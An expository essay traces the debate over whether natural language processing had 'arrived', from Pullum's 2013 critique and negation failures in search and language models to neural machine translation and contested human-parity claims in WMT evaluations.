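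## The 2013 dispute over whether language processing had arrived

Two years after Watson's victory, the linguist Geoffrey Pullum complained that he had been waiting 30 years for natural language processing and that it still had not arrived. Pullum, a professor at the University of Edinburgh and co-author of a comprehensive grammar of English, made his case in four posts for *The Chronicle of Higher Education* in May 2013. He thought the field had produced useful substitutes for language processing and had stopped trying to build the real thing, though he did not dispute anyone's test scores.

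### Pullum's argument

Pullum used "NLP" to mean the analysis of a sentence's grammar and meaning. *What is Happening with Natural Language Processing?* (Kerwin, 2013) reproduces a passage in which he says a computer would need enough syntax to identify the sentence, enough semantics to extract its literal meaning, and enough pragmatics to infer what the speaker intended. For example, someone who asks "Do you know when the bank closes?" is literally asking about the listener's knowledge, but wants to know the closing time. In the 1980s Pullum was convinced that computers would soon do the basics of this. In 2013 he knew of no "available system" that could answer freely worded questions on its own "via general syntactic and semantic analysis."

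He chose those words carefully. "General" excludes LUNAR and the database interfaces, which parsed questions about one subject. "Available" excludes Watson, which the public could not use. "Via" matters most, because it excludes any system that answers correctly by another method. Watson did parse its clues, but it mostly searched for text and weighed evidence.

Pullum argued that nobody had built such a system because three simpler technologies had become good enough to remove the pressure to do so. One was Google's search engine, which finds pages containing the user's keywords and ranks them partly by which other pages link to them. *Keyword Search, Plus a Little Magic* (Durusau, 2013), one of the blogger Patrick Durusau's reposts from the series, includes Pullum's remark that this largely eliminated the need to parse full sentences and turn them into database queries. Someone who wonders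 whether there are lizards that have no legs but are not snakes can do the language processing themselves, by reducing the question to the keywords "legless lizard", and then read the answer in the search results.

Pullum's next example was automated telephone systems. A bank's system asks, "Do you want to pay a bill or transfer funds between accounts?" Most callers answer with one of those two phrases. The program only has to tell them apart by sound, and "pay" doesn't sound like the start of "transfer." Pullum called this "noise-burst classification," a phrase that Durusau (2013), in *Speech Recognition vs. Language Processing*, thought accurate but offensive.

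The last substitute was Google Translate, which did not analyze grammar or meaning but was useful enough to give companies another reason not to invest in anything better. Pullum still expected NLP to come, but he thought the three technologies together would probably delay it for "another decade or so," according to the excerpt in Durusau (2013), *NLP Weather*.

### Why "not" defeats a keyword search

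Pullum's test question was "Which UK papers are not part of the Murdoch empire?" He reported that Google returned an estimated two million or more pages about Rupert Murdoch and the newspapers his company owned, instead of the papers he had asked about. Reversing the order of the words could produce identical results. Putting the question in quotation marks made things worse, because Google then searched for that exact wording. *Why Are We Still Waiting for Natural Language Processing?* (Durusau, 2013) quotes Pullum's guess that the only page containing it was his own post.

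A simple keyword engine keeps an index of the pages on which each word occurs. It looks up the words of the query and ranks the pages that contain them. Suppose the index covers only two pages. One reads "The UK papers in the Murdoch empire include The Sun and The Times," and the other reads "The Daily Telegraph belongs to the Barclay family." The first page contains "UK," "papers," "Murdoch" and "empire." The second contains none of these words, so the engine ranks it last or leaves it out, although it is the page that helps answer the question.

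Matching the word "not" would not help, because it occurs on a huge number of pages about every subject. Many users had stopped typing such words anyway. The American Scholar's *Well, Hey There, Search* gives the typical search length as three or four words, with function words like "is" and "on" long gone. In *The Chronicle*'s question, however, "not" means that the papers Murdoch owns should be removed from the set of UK papers. A program has to work out that "not" applies to being part of Murdoch's empire, and that the answer should include only British newspapers instead of everything in the world that he doesn't own.

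Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* suggested a workaround in which the user asks for the major UK papers, then for the UK papers in the Murdoch empire, and removes the second list from the first. The blog's author agreed that finding the right larger set was a hard problem for a machine, but was more amazed at how close Google could get without solving it. That reaction is reasonable for anyone who judges by usefulness, though the workaround again leaves the user to do the logic.

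Specialists already knew about the flaw. *Deep Natural Language Processing for Web-scale Search* (Kaplan, 2009) argued for deeper analysis on the grounds that keyword systems could not filter results by the semantic relations the user has in mind. Ronald Kaplan had worked on Powerset, a search engine that parsed sentences. Microsoft bought Powerset in 2008, and by 2013 Powerset's web address led to Microsoft's own search engine, Bing.

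### Phipps's replies

Christopher Phipps, a linguist who had worked for an early question-answering company, replied on his blog to each of Pullum's posts. He first objected, in The Lousy Linguist's *Pullum’s NLP Lament* (2013), that Pullum was limiting "NLP" to programs that mimic human processing, when 99 percent of the people who use the term mean something broader. Pullum had written that there were no commercial NLP products, and Phipps named three companies that sold them.

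Phipps was right about the word, but this does little to weaken Pullum's argument. Pullum could have called the missing technology "automatic understanding" and kept the rest of his argument, since Google would still have returned the wrong newspapers.

In a stronger objection, Phipps asked what engineers were supposed to implement, since linguists had no agreed analysis of how people understand a sentence. He wrote that four leading theorists would analyze the Murdoch question in four vastly different ways. In The Lousy Linguist's *Blame the linguists!* (2013), he doubted that even Pullum's grammar would be enough to build a working question-answering program, and expected a program based on it to make at least as many howlers as Google Translate. Pullum was in a poor position to disagree, since in *Computational Linguistics and Generative Linguistics* (2009) he had found it remarkable that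 computational linguists still had any relationship with the dominant school of syntactic theory.

If Phipps was right, NLP in Pullum's sense had not arrived, but the cause was ignorance, not a lack of commercial pressure. The history mostly supports him. As Durusau pointed out, the Cold War put plenty of pressure on researchers to translate Russian, and they still failed. Phipps added that Cyc, a long-running project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, and a similar effort to annotate the web had taken decades and hundreds of millions of dollars, with comparatively little success.

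Powerset is the best evidence for Pullum. Phipps first wrote that millions of people were using Powerset's technology through Bing, then added a correction the next day after hearing that Microsoft had incorporated little of it. Microsoft owned both a parser and a search engine, but mostly ran the search engine without the parser. It is hard to know whether Microsoft saw no demand for better answers or found that parsing did not improve them enough.

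MIT Technology Review's *AI's Language Problem* (2016) reports that Google had also moved beyond keywords by then, using a learned system called RankBrain to interpret the text of pages. The statistical work that Pullum considered a distraction turned out to be the more direct route to systems that can now answer his question. These systems descend from next-word prediction models that speech and translation researchers had developed for the products he blamed for the delay.

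Phipps's last objection was that human-like output is a more valuable goal than human-like processing. A commenter on his blog compared language software to a telescope, which extends the eye without imitating it. Output surely does matter more to most users, but knowing a system's method helps predict where it will fail. A translation program that processes only a few words at a time will lose verbs in long clauses, and a search engine that ignores word order will fail on queries containing "not." Pullum's examples were failures of both output and process, so Phipps could not dismiss them by saying that only output counts.

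Both men overstated their case on speech. Pullum wrote that the extent to which telephone systems understood speech was "essentially zero." Phipps replied that dictation software could already transcribe continuous speech and pass the text to a parser. This was true, but Pullum's narrower claim, that recognizers could not reliably identify arbitrary sentences, was also fair at the time. At the 18.5 percent word error rate that Microsoft reported on telephone conversations in 2011, a recognizer would transcribe a ten-word sentence correctly only about 13 percent of the time if the errors were independent.

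### Twenty years of progress as a percentage

While Pullum and Phipps were arguing over what the field should have achieved, the economist Robin Hanson was informally polling artificial intelligence researchers on how far their subjects had come. The poll, reported in *AI Progress Estimate*, began in 2012, when he asked a few researchers with 20 years' experience how much of the distance to human-level ability their subject had covered in that time. He added more answers over the next five years as he met people at conferences. He asked them to judge each subject as researchers had conceived it 20 years earlier, so that they could not redefine it around whatever had worked. Pullum also judged the field against its older ambitions.

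| Researcher | Date | Subject | Distance covered in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell | October 2012 | Reasoning by analogy | 5%, no acceleration |
| Murray Shanahan | December 2012 | Representing knowledge | 10%, no acceleration |
| Claire Cardie | October 2013 | Natural language processing | 20% |
| Henry Kautz | April 2016 | Language | 10%, faster in the last five years |

Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, told Hanson in August 2014 that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from not usable to usable in 20 years, but that deeper question answering still had far to go. He gave no percentage. His answer is compatible with Cardie's, because a technology can become useful to hundreds of millions of people while covering only a fifth of the distance to human ability.

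Hanson thought that estimates of 5 to 10 percent implied at least another century of work, and perhaps many centuries. If a field covers a fraction p of the distance in 20 years and continues at the same speed, the remaining time in years is

20 × (1 − p) / p

Cardie's 20 percent gives 80 years, which would put human-level language ability in 2093. Kautz's 10 percent gives 180 years, or 2196. Neither expert was measuring anything precisely, yet the ten-percentage-point difference between their estimates moves the date by about a century.

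The calculation also assumes that there is a single distance to measure, which the answers about constraint satisfaction, the problem of finding values that meet a set of conditions, give some reason to doubt. Boi Faltings said machines had surpassed people at this 20 years earlier, and Kautz said they had been on par with people. But Francesca Rossi, an expert in the closely related subject of constraint reasoning, put its progress at 10 percent. Because their answers differ so much, these experts were probably measuring progress toward different goals.

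The assumption of constant speed matters even more. If Cardie was right about the 20 percent, but the speed of progress had been doubling every ten years and continued to do so, the remaining 80 percent would take 20 years instead of 80. If the speed doubled every five years, it would take about 11, and the field would have reached human level around the end of 2024. All three dates fit her answer equally well. When Hanson asked about acceleration, most of his early respondents had noticed none, so constant speed was a defensible guess in 2012. Kautz warned in 2016 that it might no longer be.

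### Pullum's questions, ten years later

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, nine and a half years after Pullum predicted a delay of a decade or so. Judged by output, his forecast was one of the most accurate in the field's history, and far better than a linear extrapolation from Cardie's estimate. Today's leading chatbots can answer the Murdoch question with a list of newspapers.

The early version was less reliable. Pullum had published new test questions in a 2018 book, and Ankerstein (2024), in *A machine that still doesn't quite understand us*, tried them on the free ChatGPT in February 2023. One was "Do people who need people need people?" Pullum's method was to form the set of people who need people and check whether its members need people. They obviously do, so the answer is yes. Google had returned links to a Barbra Streisand song. ChatGPT called it a philosophical question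 with no definitive answer, yet it correctly answered yes to "Do people who wear hats wear hats?", which has the same structure. Later versions did better on the first question.

Ankerstein also asked which states border American states that border Texas. Google listed the states next to Texas. ChatGPT first found those states and then their neighbors, as the question requires, but it included the Gulf of Mexico among the states. When Ankerstein asked again later in the conversation, it gave only the states next to Texas and named Oklahoma twice. ChatGPT could evidently handle the question's grammar, but not every time.

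### Negation in search engines and language models

Negation still caused errors long after keyword search had stopped being the main alternative. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, completed "A robin is not a ____" with "robin" and "bird," according to Quanta Magazine (2023). "Robin" and "bird" often occur together, with or without "not" between them.

Neural search engines, which compare numerical representations of texts instead of matching words, had the same weakness. A benchmark called NevIR tests them with pairs of documents that differ only in a negation, such as "The box is locked" and "The box is unlocked." Each document has its own query, and the system gets credit only if it ranks the right document first for both queries. Random ranking would succeed on a quarter of the pairs, while a system that ignored negation would prefer the same document both times and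 score zero. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) repeated the original experiments and confirmed that most of the older systems scored at or below the random level. The best newer approach, in which a large language model ranks a list of documents, improved on earlier methods but still did worse than people.

They also found that training on NevIR did not reliably help with another benchmark, which uses queries like "What other flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands?" Most of the systems seem to have learned the patterns of one test instead of a general rule for exclusion. Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers*, had some success with training data that balanced different types of negation, which let models learn the NevIR task faster.

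*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which larger models were no more sensitive to negation than smaller ones, and sometimes less, unless developers had trained them to follow instructions. In the 2026 paper's own tests, accuracy changed greatly depending on whether the same negation was written as a prefix or as the word "not."

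*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six openly available models on 648 pairs of incomplete sentences, each with one plain and one negated version, and checked which of two possible answers each model preferred. One model completed "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird." The models chose correctly for 92 to 97 percent of the plain sentences but only 45 to 58 percent of the negated ones, where guessing would give 50 percent.

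Yet in at least 95 percent of the pairs, adding the negation shifted the model's probabilities toward the correct answer. If the negation cuts the odds of "bird" over the alternative from 50 to 1 to 3 to 1, the effect is large, but the answer is still wrong. Zhou and colleagues traced much of the problem to later stages of the network, which favored words that commonly go together and overrode what the models had learned about "not." Switching off the parts responsible raised accuracy on negated sentences to between 64 and 69 percent.

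The other experiment, reported in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026), included commercial models. It inserted a negation into questions that a model had answered correctly, producing questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?" GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer in 52 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40 percent. The rate ranged from 37 to 71 percent across all eight models, and models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident of it.

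These are high failure rates for models released in 2026, though neither commercial model was its company's strongest. They are weak evidence about how often models would fail on questions like Pullum's, which have an obvious purpose. Nobody normally needs to know what is not the capital of Spain, and a person who saw that question without any context might take "not" for a typing error. Training can at least partly fix the weakness. Yoon and colleagues used negated questions from one collection to train one model, Gemma 3-12B, to make a larger correction when it was more confident. The share of cases in which it changed its answer rose from 58 to 97 percent on that collection and from 47 to 85 percent on five others.

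The two groups cite different accounts of how people handle negation. Zhou and colleagues cite research suggesting that the brain builds a representation of the negated idea, so that "not gas" brings solids and liquids to mind. Yoon and colleagues cite studies in which people first retrieve the original idea and then use it to decide what to exclude. Both accounts might be true, but thirteen years after Phipps's complaint, engineers who wanted to copy the human process would still have to choose between them.

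### Whether text is enough

Pullum's "via" raises the question of whether a system understands language, which counting its correct answers cannot settle, because it might answer every question well without understanding any of them. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known recent argument for this in 2020. They distinguished form (the marks or sounds of language) from meaning, which they defined as the relation between form and what a speaker intends to communicate. They argued that a system trained only on form has nothing from which to learn that relation.

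In their illustration, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows nothing about life on land, but once it can predict the replies very well, it cuts the cable and takes one person's place. The deception works for small talk. Then the person on the other island says a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, and the octopus, which has never encountered a bear or a stick, can't give a useful answer. Bender later coined the phrase "stochastic parrot" for a system that strings words together by probability "without any reference to meaning," as Language Hat's *linguist vs chatbots* quotes it.

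The argument is narrower than Searle's, which applies to every computer program. Bender and Koller object only to learning from form alone, and developers now also train leading models on images and on people's ratings of their answers. In the octopus story, Bender and Koller also predict that the deception will fail when something unfamiliar happens, which has not held up well. Current models can give sensible advice about bears and sticks because people have written a great deal about both. A defender can reply that the reader supplies the meaning of the model's words. That may be right, but then the argument no longer predicts any particular mistake.

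Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, who study language with computational methods, looked at what language models had learned and argued in a journal article that linguists should take the models seriously. About two dozen commentaries followed. Futrell and Mahowald's reply, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), describes a mistake they found in many of the objections. These critics reason that language depends on hierarchical structure, that language models learn statistics from strings of words, and that Noam Chomsky showed in 1957 that such statistics are not enough. Futrell and Mahowald answer that Chomsky's point applied to simple models like n-grams. A system that learns from strings can still form an internal representation of structure, just as children learn grammar from a stream of sound.

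Futrell and Mahowald give the example of turning statements into questions. To make a question from "The dog that is barking can swim," a speaker moves "can" to the front. A program that moved the first auxiliary verb would produce "Is the dog that barking can swim?" In 2018 researchers found that neural networks trained on this task learned to move the first auxiliary. In 2025 another team trained models on the same data in a more realistic way, and those models learned the rule that depends on sentence structure. Futrell and Mahowald also cite experiments in which researchers changed a model's internal representation of grammar and observed the effect on its output, which is better evidence than good answers alone.

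If Futrell and Mahowald are right, language models do a good deal of the syntactic analysis that Pullum was waiting for, although nobody programmed it into them. They concede that the models' implicit parses can be wrong and do not always generalize as people's parses do. Some commentators were more critical. Bolhuis and colleagues called the models "useless for linguistics," and Murphy and colleagues wrote that they do not infer grammar the way humans do. Others accepted that the models' linguistic behavior is impressive but doubted that it reveals much about people. Philip Resnik, as well as Nair and Phillips, pointed out that two systems can produce the same behavior by different processes.

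Murphy and colleagues had asked models whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" was grammatical, given that the made-up word "glart" could mean a kind of alien or the act of pleasing. Futrell and Mahowald admitted they were not sure how to answer, because the instructions don't specify how the verb works. When they tried the question on Claude Opus 4.6, it gave the answer Murphy and colleagues had intended and added that the answer might change if the verb's subject and object were reversed. Three years earlier, ChatGPT had told Ankerstein that a much easier sentence from Pullum's book, "My scurrop is capable of troodling a bivit," had no clear syntax.

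## Neural machine translation and the claim of human parity

When Pullum complained about Google Translate in 2013, it still assembled its output from stored phrases. In March 2018, researchers at Microsoft announced that their neural system translated Chinese news as well as professionals did.

### One network instead of several parts

Engineers built the parts of a phrase-based system separately and then balanced them against one another. In 2014 groups at Google and the University of Montreal showed that a single neural network could do the whole translation. Its encoder turns the source sentence into numbers. Its decoder then writes the translation one word at a time, choosing each word based on the source sentence and every word written so far. During training, a program adjusts all the network's weights together to make the next word of a human translation more probable. The decoder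 is in effect a language model that also has access to the source, and unlike an n-gram model, it can use context from more than four words back.

The first versions encoded every sentence as a list of numbers of the same length, and they translated long sentences badly. In September 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio published a solution called attention. The encoder keeps a separate list of numbers for each source word, and before writing each output word the decoder calculates how much weight to give each list.

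Take the German sentence *Ich habe den Hund gesehen*, which is word for word "I have the dog seen." Suppose that the decoder has written "I" and needs the next word. It compares its current state with the numbers for each German word and gives the five words scores of, say, 1, 3, 0, 2 and 4. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of a word = e^(its score) / (the sum of e^(score) over all the source words)

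The row for "saw" in this table comes from those scores. The other rows are also invented but typical of what a trained network produces.

| | Ich | habe | den | Hund | gesehen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| saw | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| the | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| dog | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.02 |

The decoder averages the source words' numbers using these weights and uses the result to help choose the next word. "Saw" draws mainly on *gesehen* and *habe*, although two other words stand between them. A phrase table could not hold *habe ... gesehen* as a unit because it stored only unbroken runs of words. The network learns the scoring along with everything else, from training data that does not mark which words correspond.

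Attention raised a neural network's BLEU score on English to French from 17.8 to 26.8, but a standard phrase-based system still scored higher, at 33.3. The network's vocabulary was limited to the 30,000 most common words of each language, and it nearly matched the phrase-based system on sentences without rarer words. Researchers at Edinburgh then got around the vocabulary limit by splitting rare words into pieces. By 2016, their systems were the best or joint best in seven of eight translation directions among systems restricted to the same training data.

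In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the Transformer, which also uses attention within a sentence, so that the numbers representing each word depend directly on the other words. Earlier networks had to process a sentence in order, but a Transformer can process all the words of a training sentence at once, which made it much faster to train on large collections of text.

### Google's 60 percent

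Google switched its Chinese-to-English service to a neural network in September 2016, and eight languages followed by November. The paper describing the system, by Yonghui Wu and colleagues, reported that it reduced translation errors by an average of 60 percent. This figure comes from ratings rather than a count of errors. People fluent in both languages scored translations of 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news sites on a scale from 0 to 6. For Chinese to English, the old system averaged 3.69, the new one 4.26 and human translators 4.64, so the new system closed 60 percent of the gap between the old system and human translators. In the other five directions tested, the figure ranged from 58 percent for English to Chinese to 87 percent for English to Spanish.

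The calculation treats the human score as perfect, and the raters saw each sentence on its own. Even so, this was remarkable progress for one change of method, and Google made the new system available to hundreds of millions of people within months. The English-to-Spanish score was 5.43, against 5.50 for human translators, so it was easy to predict that somebody would soon claim human parity.

### Microsoft's claim

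Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, defined a system as having reached parity if there is no statistically significant difference between the scores people give its translations and the scores they give human translations of the same text. Xuedong Huang, whose group had announced parity in speech recognition, was a co-author. The definition is clear and testable, but careless raters make parity easier to reach because they make any difference harder to detect.

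The test set was 2,001 Chinese sentences from the 2017 round of WMT, an annual shared evaluation of machine translation. Microsoft commissioned a new translation from professionals. It then hired bilingual crowd workers, who saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time and rated from 0 to 100 how well the English conveyed the meaning. The best system, which combined the output of several networks, and the professional translation both averaged close to 69, with no significant difference between them. The system scored significantly higher than a translation by non-professionals recruited online.

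### Professionals and whole articles

Microsoft published its data, and two groups of researchers soon repeated the comparison with different raters. For *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), Läubli, Sennrich and Volk hired professional translators and showed them Microsoft's output beside the professional translation, without saying which was which. Some judged single sentences and some whole articles.

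| | Preferred machine | No preference | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Accuracy, whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency, whole articles | 22% | 29% | 50% |

Microsoft had measured accuracy on single sentences, the only one of the four conditions in which the professionals did not favor the human translation. They slightly preferred the machine in that condition, but the difference was not statistically significant. An article about a service on the messaging app WeChat for asking drivers to move their cars shows why context matters. The human translator called the service "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. The system, which translated each sentence separately, used "Twitter Move Car," "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move." A rater who sees one of these sentences alone might accept the name,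 but a reader of the whole article would wonder whether the names referred to the same service.

*Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), by Antonio Toral, Sheila Castilho and colleagues, found that about half of the Chinese sentences in the test were translations of English news articles, commissioned by WMT's organizers. Translated text tends to be simpler and to keep traces of the original, so it is easier to translate back into English than text first written in Chinese. Raters clearly preferred the human translation for sentences originally written in Chinese, but the study found no significant difference for the others. Toral's group also showed raters the sentences in their original order, and compared professional translators with other bilingual people. The professionals agreed with one another more and saw a wider gap between the human and machine translations.

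The claim of parity was correct only in a fairly narrow sense. In 2018 Microsoft's system conveyed the meaning of isolated news sentences about as accurately as a professional, at least when half of those sentences had originally been written in English. It did not translate Chinese news articles as well as a professional, though most people would have taken the announcement to mean that it did. But a few years earlier, no one would have needed whole articles and expert raters to tell a machine translation from a professional one.

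Members of both groups later jointly published *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), which advised evaluators to use professional translators as raters, judge whole documents, rate fluency as well as accuracy, and use texts originally written in the source language. Evaluations under these conditions kept overturning earlier results. At WMT in 2019, systems appeared to match or beat people in three translation directions involving English, German and Russian. Toral re-ran the evaluation in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) and rejected every claim except parity for English to German. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), professionals marked individual errors in the best output from WMT's 2020 round, including English to German, and clearly preferred the human translations.

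### Hofstadter's towels

Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, attacked Google's neural system in *The Atlantic* in January 2018, six weeks before Microsoft's announcement. The opening of his essay, reprinted in ArtsJournal's *The Shallowness of Google Translate* (2018), describes how he learned that a friend who spoke good Danish and a Danish guest who spoke fluent English were emailing each other through Google Translate. Hofstadter could not see why two intelligent people would do this.

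Hofstadter's first test was a remark about a couple who own everything in pairs: "There's his car and her car, his towels and her towels," and so on. *Douglas Hofstadter on the limitations of machine translation* (2018) quotes his explanation that this is hard to translate because French words for "his" and "her" agree with the thing owned, not the owner. Google produced *sa voiture et sa voiture, ses serviettes et ses serviettes*, which a French reader would take as the same car twice and the same towels twice. Hofstadter wrote *sa voiture à elle et sa voiture à lui*, adding "hers" and "his" to keep the contrast. When he had Google translate his French back into English, both cars became "his."

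The example is well chosen because each part of Google's translation is correct. *Sa voiture* can mean either "his car" or "her car." Only someone who sees that the original sentence is about a contrast will notice that the translation has lost it. Hofstadter said that when he translates, he first takes in the ideas of a passage and then looks for a natural way to express them. Paper Republic's *Douglas Hofstadter on Machine Translation* quotes his description of these ideas "triggering all sorts of related ideas." He thought Google's program had no ideas to work from.

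Hofstadter also tried German and a passage from a memoir by the Chinese playwright Yang Jiang, which he reproduces in *South Study Walking* (2018). The odd title is Google's rendering of an old term for scholars who attended the emperor in his study.

The replies mostly disputed Hofstadter's standard. *Doug Hofstadter, Flight, and AI* (2018), a blog post by an admirer, agreed that Google Translate did not usually match even good human translators, but its author found the program extremely useful and used it all the time. On the linguistics blog Language Log, *Don't blame Google Translate* summed up the complaint as Google "not being as good as" Hofstadter at translating from three languages. Its author translated the Chinese passage himself before looking at either version, which was a fairer way to judge its difficulty.

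Hofstadter picked his examples to make Google fail, but they identify a kind of error that ratings of ordinary news sentences would rarely reveal. His argument that the program lacked understanding was about more than these errors, but they were the part anyone could check, and they did not last. Current language models generally preserve the distinction between the couple's cars. Hofstadter also wrote that he saw no reason in principle why machines could not think some day.

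### Language models against human translators

By 2025 nearly every team that entered WMT was using a large language model. The evaluation also followed most of the advice from 2020. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports results for sixteen language pairs, using documents originally written in the source language. For most pairs, raters saw several paragraphs of a document together, marked each error as minor or major, and then scored each paragraph from 0 to 100.

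Human translations were available for fifteen of the pairs. They came first or joint first in only six. The strongest model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched or beat them in ten. These are some of the average scores:

| | Human translation | Best machine translation |
|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 |
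| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |

The change came quickly. Human translations had been first or joint first in 7 of 11 language pairs in 2024. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, looked at the smaller group of pairs for which annotators also classified each error, and found that the human translation ranked first in 5 of 6 pairs in 2022 and 2023 but in none of 3 in 2024.

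Some of the human translations were not very good. Kim and colleagues found that annotators had marked at least one error in between 19 and 87 percent of the human-translated segments, depending on the language pair. Different sponsors hired different agencies, and Kocmi and colleagues caution that these translations do not get the checking that a sworn translation or a published novel does. A system that beats them has beaten ordinary commissioned translations of difficult text, which is still a meaningful standard because most of the translation people pay for is of this kind.

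The choice of raters may matter as much as it did in 2018. Professional translators, or linguists with experience of judging translations, rated six of the fifteen pairs, and the human version came first or joint first in five of them. A paid online crowd or a group of linguists, researchers and students in Prague rated the other nine, and the human version came first only once. The raters may not have caused this difference, since the first six pairs include Icelandic and Estonian, in which machines are weaker anyway. But it is a reason to trust the Russian result less than the Chinese one, where experienced raters also put several machines ahead.

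A researcher with experience as a translator re-rated 40 Serbian documents because some of the crowd's annotations looked wrong. The crowd had left nonexistent words unmarked and had penalized some systems heavily for using the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic. The researcher gave Gemini 87.4 and the human translator 86.9, whereas the crowd had put Gemini 2.5 points ahead on the same documents. The researcher also marked unusually idiomatic passages, which made up 4.2 percent of the human translator's words, 3.6 percent of Gemini's, and under 1 percent of GPT-4.1's.

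Speech was the hardest type of text to translate, and literature got the highest scores. The best system averaged 71 on speech and 97 on literature for English to Estonian. For speech, most systems worked from automatic transcripts that already contained mistakes, while raters compared the result with the video. The high literature scores need careful reading, because the English "literature" was two chapters of one amateur story from a fan-fiction site, and the organizers did not have enough stories to select the difficult ones. They also point out that raters who look for errors may give full marks to a flat translation that contains none.

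### Why the tests became harder

The 2025 findings are subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets." For news, speech and social media, the organizers used a model to predict from the source text alone how badly systems would translate each document, and kept the most difficult ones. They also took their English news from opinion pieces, which tend to have a more complex style than news reports. Without such steps, the test would be near saturation. WMT24++ is a test in 55 languages and dialects built on the 2024 round. In *North Small Translate* (2026), the AI company Cohere calls it mostly "solved" and describes the 2026 test as much harder.

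Automatic scores had also become unreliable because they favored systems trained to score well on them, much as BLEU had favored systems that chose words by n-gram counts. In 2025 a system based on Tencent's Hunyuan model ranked first by automatic scores in every language pair but one, yet human raters usually ranked other systems above it. Its developers had used two such scores as a training signal.

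Human judgment is not very consistent at this level either. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent reports that ten professional annotators scored the same 651 translations between English and Chinese from 0 to 100. For a typical translation, the standard deviation of their scores was almost 16 points. Averaging over hundreds of paragraphs removes much of this noise but not a rater's consistent bias, and in 2025 one person did all the English-to-Czech ratings.

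For 2026, WMT stopped supplying human translations for many language pairs, and for some others it used machine output that people had corrected. To replace the missing translations, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, had seven models translate every document and used automatic quality scores to choose the best version. They then ranked 30 systems by how closely their output resembled the chosen versions. This ranking agreed with that of the human raters slightly better than a ranking based on translations that people had written from scratch (0.83 against 0.82, where 1 means the same order). Researchers had for decades scored systems by their resemblance to a human translation, and in this test comparing them with a machine translation worked just as well. But the machine translations introduced a bias of their own. GPT-5.5, which had supplied 23 percent of the chosen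 versions, came first in resemblance to them but only eighth with the human raters.

### Languages with little text

Neural translation systems need many examples, and early ones could behave strangely without them. In 2018 people noticed that typing "dog" about twenty times and setting Google Translate to translate from Maori to English produced a warning about the end of the world. The decoder had learned to write fluent English but had almost nothing to base it on. Phrase-based systems usually failed by producing gibberish, which is less likely to mislead readers than a fluent mistranslation.

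A common failure now is fluent output in the wrong language. Many systems at WMT in 2025 produced standard written Arabic when asked for Egyptian Arabic, and Swahili when asked for Maasai, which is spoken in Kenya and Tanzania. Selecting translations by automatic score can make this worse. When Kanojia and colleagues first did this for Kazakh, 51 of the 198 selected translations were in Russian. For Belarusian, 50 were in Ukrainian and 13 in Russian.

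Maasai had the worst results in the 2025 evaluation, with Gemini averaging 9.8 out of 100 and the human translator 9.6. These similar scores do not show parity, because the raters hardly agreed with one another, and a score below 10 for a professional's work suggests that something went wrong with either the translation or the rating. Yet speakers of Bhojpuri, an Indian language that WMT also classed as having very scarce data, gave Gemini 94.9 and the human translator 92.6.

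Tencent's figures suggest that the gap narrowed considerably in 2026. On 64 less-used languages paired with English, its previous model scored 68 out of 100 and its new one 93. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 94 on the same 64 languages and 95 on a set of 33 mostly larger ones. Two other language models scored the translations, and the test sentences have been public since 2022, so the true gap is probably wider. The average for the 2026 WMT test also left out Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi, three small European languages that *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) had announced as additions that year.

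### What translators do now

ALPAC found in 1966 that correcting machine output cost more than translating from scratch. Correction is now routine commercial work. An agency or its client runs the text through a machine, and a translator fixes the result, usually for a lower rate per word. The method can produce very good translations. Kim, Park and Kim used an automatic judge to rank the 2026 WMT entries in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026). Machine translations that people had corrected came first or second in every language pair where they appeared, while translations people had written from scratch had an average rank of 13. The judge may have ranked text higher for being polished, so this result is only suggestive.

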